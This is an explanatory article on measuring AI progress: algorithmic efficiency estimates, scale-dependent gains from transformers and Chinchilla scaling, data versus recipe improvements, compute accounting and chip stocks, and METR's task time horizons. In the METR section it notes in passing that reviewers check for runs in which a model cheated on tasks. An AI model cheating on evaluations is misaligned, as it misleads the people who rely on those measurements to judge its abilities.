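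Developers with better algorithms may use more data, because skill in designing algorithms may go together with skill in collecting data, or less, because a company whose methods already put it ahead has less reason to pay for more. Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, setting the true rate at 45 percent a year. The fit gave 16.5 percent when the correlation between the quality of methods and the logarithm of dataset size was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much the simulated developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

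The rate from the 2024 fit may be too high. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the methods fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. Dividing by 0.37 instead of 0.04 makes the rate about nine times smaller. Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", because the two studies differ in many other ways.

The ninefold figure also assumes that β changes while b stays the same, which is hard to justify. The 2024 equation left out the part of the loss that no model can avoid, and a curve fitted to the whole loss is flatter than one fitted only to the part that can still fall. This shrinks b and β together and hardly affects their ratio. If selection were the cause, b would be wrong too, because the fit would attribute some of the improvement from more text to the passage of time. Under Whitfill's equations, which ignore the number of parameters, raising β to 0.37 lowers b by 0.33 times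 the yearly growth in the logarithm of dataset size. Since b is only 0.036, dataset growth of 12 percent a year would reduce it to zero, which would mean no progress. Datasets grew much faster than that, so selection can't explain the whole gap between β values of 0.04 and 0.37.

Whitfill's premise is still sound. Mertens and colleagues found that differences between developers explain at least 14 percent of the variation in models' scores. They estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as effectively as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as effectively. Companies with larger models seemed to be less efficient, which would make fitted rates too high, but the pattern was not statistically significant.

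### Taking a Transformer apart

Whitfill suggested experiments as a remedy. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran them in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to test the estimate that better methods were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute by 2023. In a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The gains below come from the paper's November 2026 revision.

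| Improvement | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| Adam, a method that adapts the size of each adjustment, in place of plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent word order | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer | 1.17-fold |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09-fold |
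| A newer schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05-fold |

Together, the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain in these small networks. From the literature, they estimated that innovations they did not test, such as better ways of splitting text into tokens, added less than another factor of 10, which puts the total below 100-fold.

The gains from separate inventions also don't multiply. Going from an early-style transformer to the modern one improved efficiency only 1.33-fold, though the product of the separately measured gains is 3.55-fold. Including the switch from the older LSTM network, the measured gain is 7.9-fold and the product is 21.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Removing one part from a design whose parts suit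 each other loses more efficiency than the part added when it was invented. Multiplying the gains reported for separate inventions therefore tends to overestimate progress.

### Gains that grow with compute

To test whether the missing gains might appear only in larger models, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes on the same web text. After subtracting an estimated unavoidable loss of 1.9, they found that the remaining loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the early transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Switching from the LSTM to the early transformer raised the exponent much more than later refinements did.

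A steeper slope means that the compute-equivalent gain depends on scale. Let the old method's excess loss be k₁C^(−a₁) and the new method's k₂C^(−a₂). If the old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with a smaller amount C′, where

$$k_2\,C'^{-a_2} = k_1\,C^{-a_1}$$

$$C' = \left(\frac{k_2}{k_1}\right)^{1/a_2} C^{a_1/a_2}$$

The gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

$$\frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{k_1}{k_2}\right)^{1/a_2} C^{\,1-a_1/a_2}$$

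If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, the gain grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. Usually, though, we know the new model's compute and want to estimate how much the old method would have needed. In terms of the new model's compute, the exponent is a₂/a₁ − 1, or 0.39, so each tenfold increase multiplies the gain by 2.4.

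The paper's fitted curves (k₁ = 39.7 and k₂ = 86.2) give these figures:

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Loss | LSTM's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 5.4 | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6-fold |
| 10¹⁷ | 4.2 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 37-fold |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.4 | 2 × 10²¹ | 220-fold |
| 10²¹ | 2.9 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1,300-fold |
| 10²³ | 2.5 | 8 × 10²⁶ | 7,900-fold |

Nobody improves the transformer at any point in this table. Its lead over the LSTM grows only because both networks get larger.

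The other change that depends on scale is in how developers divide compute between parameters and training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule that put most of any increase in compute into parameters. DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. By the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, a run of 10²³ FLOP should have about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens of text under the old rule, but 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens under the new one. The error wasted little compute in the 2020 experiments, but it wasted more as models grew. Correcting it saves about a fifth of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, while the gain is 7-fold at 10²³ FLOP and would be 46-fold at 10²⁵.

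Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold at 2023 compute levels. The Chinchilla correction and the replacement of the LSTM account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale, leaving less than a 3-fold gain for everything else. The total is about 15 percent of the 22,000-fold estimate, but about 80 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. An earlier version of the paper gave totals of 6,930-fold by 2023 and 21,400-fold by 2025. Commentary that still uses these larger totals includes Epoch AI's survey of efficiency estimates and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026).

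### Fast progress against one baseline, none against another

With gains of this kind, the rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose a developer adopts a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, and then trains a larger version every year without changing anything else. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this design halves the compute needed at any scale. The developer's models then remain twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer from the first year to the last, which counts as zero progress, but they improve by 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM.

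In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who says he has no experience training language models, argues that the 2024 estimate is mostly an artefact of this kind. He imagines that developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then only made them larger. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold by 2025, that growth would look like continued invention.

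One reader of Byrnes's post objected that the 2024 data include transformers of many sizes from different years, so the fit should have shown it if later ones were no better at equal compute. That is right in principle, but date and compute rise together in the data, and the equation gives every kind of network the same exponents. The artefact probably accounts for some of the estimate, but nobody has shown how much. Ho, Denain and colleagues also assume in their later study that gains are the same at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

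### How far small experiments can reach

The experiments behind the scale argument were very small, with final runs that took three days on eight graphics chips of a 2017 model. Anson Ho objects in Epoch AI's survey that extending the results from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP means "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The gap is wider for the LSTM, whose largest runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so only the first row of the table above is within the range of the experiments. The last row assumes that the LSTM's curve stays straight for almost ten more powers of ten, up to roughly the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

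Small errors in the slopes can therefore change the total greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues kept the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP and changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also warn that few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

It is also too early to conclude that the smaller refinements don't depend on scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that academic-scale training, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, "all but hides" differences between network designs that show up in larger runs. Even the academic-scale run takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, thousands of times more than Gundlach and colleagues used. The gain from mixture-of-experts designs may also depend on scale. Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another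 that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, but within each study the gain grows with compute.

Regressions by Mertens and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether efficiency gains in full-sized models depend on scale. They split 122 models from major developers at the median compute. Converting their coefficients into compute shows that shared progress over about 19 months was equivalent to a 51-fold increase in compute for the larger models but only 1.7-fold for the smaller ones, as expected if gains need scale. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, and much of the compute data for the largest models is guesswork. They also found no significant change over time in how strongly scores depend on compute, although methods that benefit more from added compute should have produced one.

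### Better training data

Other researchers think the remainder is mostly better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but does far better on tests. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training text included a lot of synthetic data (text written by other models), such as mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests. AI companies also pay experts to write examples, and Millidge puts the yearly revenue of two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at about $1 billion each.

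Millidge admits to having no detailed evidence. The Qwen3 comparison doesn't settle the question, because Qwen3 was also trained on much more text and part of its advantage comes from extra compute.

Ho finds the explanation plausible because model designs have changed so little. His best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would mean a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. That seems far too much to come from the differences between their designs. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, could account for part of the gain. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute.

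Some of that saving is an accounting effect, because the 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the original model. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft is highly efficient, which may have a similar explanation, since its Phi models were trained largely on synthetic text. Ho is unsure that data can explain everything, because several studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress. But he also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

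Data and scale may also explain different estimates. Byrnes points out that better training data does little to improve a model's predictions of a fixed text collection, so it probably contributed less to the 2.7-fold rate from 2024. It can contribute much more to estimates based on test scores, such as the 6-fold rate from 2025.

### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new data

Millidge proposed settling the question by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han ran almost exactly this experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose a public training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, made of pages that Reddit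 users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to pick useful pages from the whole web. Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy tests.

Using newer data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and using newer recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 66 percent of the combined gain.

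Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap heavily. Going from the oldest recipe and data to the newest improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years, while multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44-fold. As with the parts of the transformer, measuring each improvement separately exaggerates the total.

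The choice of tests also affects the result. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because such texts help little with the everyday multiple-choice questions in the tests. The comparison also starts in 2019, so it leaves out the switch to transformers, which brought the largest gain from an algorithm.

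A rougher check on full training costs comes from Byrnes. Nanochat, a small open model by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold saving might break down:

| Source | Saving |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold |
| Better learning algorithms | 5-fold |
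| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5-fold |

Only the total was measured. Byrnes chose the factors to show that his account could fit it, and other factors would fit as well. In his account, the efficiency of learning algorithms has improved less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. A commenter listed 15 newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimizer called Muon that supposedly doubles efficiency by itself. A co-author of the study replied that many of these came after 2023, the last year it covers.

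### Data gains that shrink with scale

The value of better data also depends on scale but, unlike the transformer's, it sometimes shrinks as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a 670-million-token sample of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1 percent. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the raw text if they went through it enough times. Large models could even benefit from extra documents whose words were in random order.

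A filter that saves compute for a small model can therefore hold back a large one by leaving it too little text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) also finds that the best filter keeps a larger share of documents as compute grows. For one web collection, the best share rises from 3 percent in small runs to a predicted 10 percent at 10²³ FLOP, and for another the prediction is 30 percent.

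This weakens Patel and Han's result as a guide to the largest models, as they acknowledge. Filtering could still help at the frontier, because Mohri and colleagues predict that the full web collection they sampled, with 240 trillion tokens, would beat a standard filtered version only from about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousand times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. These experiments also don't cover synthetic data or expert-written examples, which add text instead of removing it.

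### Comparing software with hardware

Measured at a fixed small scale, software has improved at about the same pace as chips:

| What improved | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipes, 2019 to 2025, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.24-fold | 39 months |
| Price-performance of AI chips, 2023 to 2025 | 1.49-fold | 21 months |
| Training data, 2019 to 2025, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.51-fold | 20 months |
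| Recipes and data together | 1.57-fold | 18 months |
| Methods since 2012, at the compute levels of 2023 | 2.1-fold | 11 months |

The last row spreads Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360-fold total over 11 years. The other rows come from Patel and Han and from Epoch AI's chip data. None of the software rows includes post-training, which produced many of the recent gains. Even so, the usual finding that software improves faster than hardware depends heavily on models having grown.

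Forethought makes the same comparison using the larger totals from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew. Had compute stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the switch to transformers. If later gains also need scale, a legal limit on training compute would stay effective for longer than the usual estimate of threefold efficiency gains a year suggests.

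Estimates of hardware and software gains can also overlap. When new chips support a shorter number format, programmers have to find a way to train with it before anyone benefits. Byrnes warns that the saving may then be counted twice, once as better hardware and again as a better algorithm.

The larger problem is that the two rates are not independent. A chip that performs twice as many operations per dollar gives small and large training runs the same gain, at least on its specification sheet, but the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows with training compute C, as C^0.39. If compute grows 5-fold a year, that gain grows 1.87-fold a year without any new ideas. An analyst using the LSTM as a baseline would then credit 28 percent of the growth in effective compute to better methods.

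An efficiency rate measured while budgets were growing doesn't apply when they are not. If budgets stopped growing, compute would rise only as fast as chips improve, by 1.49-fold a year. The gain over the LSTM would then grow only 1.17-fold a year, so effective compute would grow 1.49 × 1.17, or 1.7-fold a year. Using the earlier efficiency rate of 1.87-fold a year would overstate this growth as 2.8-fold.

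## Which compute to count, from 2025

Nearly all estimates of growth in training compute and in efficiency start from the number of operations in each model's final training run. GPT-5, which OpenAI released as its main model in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 at coding, search and many other useful tasks, but it very likely used less training compute. Each earlier full generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before.

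### Why GPT-5 needed less

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop in compute to advances in post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training much more valuable. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same overall performance. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies from test to test.

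OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Post-training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and it needs special training data that takes months to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding.

Improving a model through post-training took little extra compute only because post-training started so small. If it takes 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, tripling it raises total compute by 2 percent. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. After eight months, it would equal pre-training compute, and tripling it again would double the total. Epoch AI therefore expected such fast growth to last not much more than a year and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more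 compute than GPT-4.5.

The prediction seems to have been right. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their maximum 16-bit speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the training took between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Our World in Data gives 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra. What other developers did is less clear. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's combined scale of test scores in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Anthropic may use less compute for its final training runs, or the estimates for its largest models may be missing.

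Even before GPT-5, the largest models were no longer reliably the most capable. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out used less than three times its compute. That means compute grew at most 1.55-fold a year for these models, doubling in 19 months at the fastest, which is not far from Moore's law. The compute used by the largest models grew about fivefold a year, but some of them, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better than smaller rivals.

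### Experiments and users

The final run is also a small part of what a developer computes. OpenAI's spending on compute, as Epoch AI and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reconstruct it from press reports, looks like this:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $5.0 billion | about $8 billion | 1.6-fold |
| Running models for users | $1.8 billion | about $8 billion | 4.5-fold |
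| Total | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 2.4-fold |

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's most expensive final run of the period. Epoch AI assumes a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour for each H100. With the midpoints of all three ranges on a logarithmic scale, the run cost

$$63{,}000 \times 122 \text{ days} \times 24 \text{ hours} \times \$2.12 \approx \$390 \text{ million}$$

or about 8 percent of the 2024 budget for research and development. If every input were at the top of its range, the cost would be $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter. OpenAI's other models add little. GPT-4o, at the top of its range of 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have cost about $70 million on the same chips. Most of the rest went to experiments, including trial runs that prepare for a final run.

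The $5 billion rests partly on an assumption. OpenAI reported $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but it had spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years, which makes $2 billion spent on research in 2024. If it meant four, the amount would be $4 billion, and the final run's share of the total would be even smaller. The reported figures also come from documents OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so spending for the last quarter is a projection.

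If the final training run uses about a tenth of a developer's research compute, the developer can make that run several times larger by running fewer experiments, without renting more chips. It can also make the final run smaller while its total research compute grows, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5.

### A teacher's compute

When a model is trained on text that a larger model wrote, the figure for its final training run also leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should include it, but leaves the question open.

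The amounts can be large. Training on D tokens takes about 6 × D operations per parameter, and writing them takes 2 × D, because it needs only forward passes. If a teacher with N_T parameters writes all the text for a student with N_S parameters, then

$$\frac{\text{compute to write the text}}{\text{compute to train the student}} = \frac{2 \times N_T \times D}{6 \times N_S \times D} = \frac{N_T}{3 N_S}$$

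A teacher model ten times the student's size uses 3.3 times as much compute to write the training text as the student uses to learn from it. Suppose the student's own training run takes 10²⁵ FLOP and the teacher's took 10²⁶. The student's training compute is then 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if we count only its own run, 4.3 × 10²⁵ if we add the compute used to write the text, and 14.3 × 10²⁵ if we also add the teacher's training.

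Including the teacher's training makes sense when measuring all the compute needed to create the student from nothing. But a teacher may have ten students and may also serve customers, so adding up the students' totals would count the teacher's training many times. A similar question arose with AlphaGo Zero, since most of its compute went into playing the games it learned from.

### Counting in H100s

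Estimates of the world's total computing power avoid these problems because they count chips, whatever the chips are doing. To add up different chip models, Epoch AI converts each into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing the top 8-bit speed on its specification sheet by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's older A100 counts as 0.32 H100e and its newer B300 as 2.53.

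A single number can't describe chips that differ in several ways. The H200 counts as exactly one H100e, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. The count also depends on the choice of 8-bit arithmetic. Based on the speeds that Del Sozzo and colleagues list, one B300 can replace about seven H100s on work that tolerates 4-bit numbers, because the H100 has no circuits for them.

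The number of chips is also an estimate. For Nvidia, Epoch AI works out the revenue from each type of chip and divides it by a typical price. The results can be checked against Jensen Huang's statement that Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, and its total in H100e is about 7 percent below Huang's.

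### Sales and the installed stock

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That total grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

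Sales in H100e rise both because factories make more chips and because each chip is faster. For example, Google buys its chips through the chip designer Broadcom. According to Epoch AI, the number of these chips Broadcom shipped rose about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. On a logarithmic scale, the extra chips account for 72 percent of the increase in computing power.

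An earlier Epoch AI page reported faster growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90 percent interval 2.7 to 4.1), which is a doubling every 7 months. According to its method section, this rate also comes from a line through quarterly sales, although the page described it as growth in total available computing capacity, meaning the installed stock. Most of the difference between 7 and 9 months therefore comes from the years covered. One year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth multiply sales by 37.5, which averages 3.3-fold a year.

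The stock really can grow at a different rate from sales, though. In this invented example, sales grow sixfold in one year and 2.5-fold a year after that, starting with no older chips:

| Year | Chips sold | Growth in sales | Total at end of year | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 2 | 6 | 6-fold | 7 | 7-fold |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5-fold | 22 | 3.1-fold |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5-fold | 59.5 | 2.7-fold |
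| 5 | 93.75 | 2.5-fold | 153.25 | 2.6-fold |

Sales growth slows in year 3, but the total keeps growing faster than sales for years because each year's sales are large compared with the small stock from before the surge. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total's growth would eventually slow to the same rate.

The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while the amount newly installed each year grew 2.7-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). These rates imply that the stock had grown nearly fourfold in 2024. Growth was slower over a longer period. In another Epoch AI series, which covers only Nvidia's chips, total computing power has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, doubling every 10 months.

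Some of the chips sold are not yet running. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e. Of these, 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, but so many chips are new that this probably makes little difference.

### Capacity for running agents

The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year from 2025 to 2026, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The 4.6-fold figure comes from an index that Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, which rates chips on memory and communication with other chips as well as on FLOP/s.

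Memory matters because a language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 performs roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations and reads roughly 3.5 × 10¹² bytes per second, so the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.07 milliseconds, but reading the parameters takes about 20 milliseconds. The chip can use the waiting time to serve nearly 300 users at once, since one reading of the parameters is enough for all of them. However, each user's conversation also takes up memory, and an agent that works through many files and commands builds up a very long one. A chip with more or faster memory can therefore run many more agents even if its arithmetic is no faster.

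Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives 1.8, so each H100e of capacity became about 80 percent more useful for running agents. Counting capacity in H100e misses this improvement. But the result covers only one year, and it describes what the chips could do, not how much work agents did.

### The leading developers' share

In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving users. The last column compares this with a world total of 16 million H100e:

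| Developer | Million H100e | 90 percent interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 11 percent |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 10 percent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 7 percent |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 6 percent |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 4 percent |
| All five | 6.13 | | 38 percent |

If only 12 million H100e were running, the five had about half of them. Most of the rest probably went to smaller developers, to systems that choose advertisements and social media posts, and to AI for images, biology and robots.

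OpenAI's figure is among the more reliable because the company has disclosed how much electricity its data centres can draw, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into chips using Nvidia's sales. For Anthropic, it relies on a memo to OpenAI's investors in which OpenAI estimated its competitor's capacity. Google and Meta don't say how they divide their chips between AI research and the rest of their business, and Epoch AI calls its assumption for Meta "pretty rough". Anthropic's total also includes chips that cloud companies use to sell access to its models, while OpenAI's leaves out those that Microsoft uses in the same way, which could increase OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter.

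Based on these power figures, OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, and 4.5-fold in 2025 alone. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's cloud spending, is nearly the same for the end of 2025 but higher for 2024, so it puts growth in 2025 at only 3.2-fold. The world's stock grew threefold that year, so OpenAI's share was probably rising.

If AI companies' computing power has been growing faster than the world's total, that can't go on for long. In a hypothetical from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's computing power, and their amount grows fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. Their share then rises by a third each year, reaching 40 percent after about two and a half years and 80 percent within five. After that, their computing power could grow no faster than the world's supply of chips.

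The largest known training run is small compared with these fleets. If the chips that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 worked on nothing else and ran at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, they could do all of GPT-6 Astra's estimated training computation in about 16 days. But no developer has shown that it can train one model on so many chips at once, so the largest single data centre is a better guide to what one run can use. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. According to its November 2026 figures, the largest is Colossus 2, which has reached 1.5 million H100e.

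The table lists these growth rates in order of size, along with the rate for speed per dollar. Moore's law would give one doubling every two years.

| Measure | Question it answers | Growth per year | Doubling time | Doublings in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-run training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | How much compute goes into one of the largest models? | 5-fold | 5.2 months | 4.6 |
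| Capacity for running agents, one year to 2026 | How much agent work could the world's chips do? | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months | 4.4 |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023 to 2025 | How much can one leading developer use for everything it does? | about 4-fold | 6 months | 4 |
| Largest data centre, since August 2024 | How much can a developer use in one place? | 3.3-fold | 7 months | 3.4 |
| World stock of AI chips, 2025 | How much computing power exists? | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 3.2 |
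| AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | How fast is the supply of new computing power growing? | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 2.6 |
| Speed per dollar of AI chips, since 2023 | How much more does the same budget buy? | 1.49-fold | 21 months | 1.2 |

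## Comparing gains in ability with Moore's law, from 2025

Chips, budgets and training compute are inputs to AI. Showing that AI itself has outpaced Moore's law requires a measure of ability that can meaningfully double. Scores on a single test can't keep doubling because they stop at 100 percent. Since 2025 researchers have used three measures without this ceiling: the length of the tasks a model can complete, an index that combines many tests, and the price of reaching a fixed score.

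### Measuring tasks by how long people take

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. The model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

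$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (T/h)^s}$$

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length T, s sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which p is one half. If s is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on two thirds of one-hour tasks and one third of four-hour tasks.

A model succeeds about half the time on tasks at its horizon, but its chances vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

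A doubling time makes sense here because time has a natural zero, so a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task in any unit. METR's first estimate, based on models released between 2019 and March 2025, was a doubling about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put it at 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). That is close to the 3.4 months given for "AI performance" in the retellings of 2019, which was really the doubling time for compute, though task length is only one measure of performance.

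### From seven months to 3.6

Much of the drop from seven months to 3.6 comes from the choice of years. METR's earlier estimates already varied this much:

| Task suite | Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 to March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Original | since 2024 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 6.4 months | 3.6-fold |
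| January 2026 | since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17-fold |

The 95 percent interval for the period since 2023 runs from 3.5 to 5.3 months, which includes the November figure. Growth has been faster since 2023 than over the whole period, but the November figure alone isn't good evidence that it sped up again during 2026.

The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed.

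By early 2026 the best models could do nearly all of METR's tasks, so the tasks could barely distinguish between them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR came to regard measurements above 16 hours as unreliable and built harder tasks for its November update. On the new tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour for the best models in March 2025. That is one doubling every 4.2 months, though the two figures come from different tasks. In January Cotra had predicted 24 hours for the end of 2026, which turned out to be close, although by March she thought it much too low.

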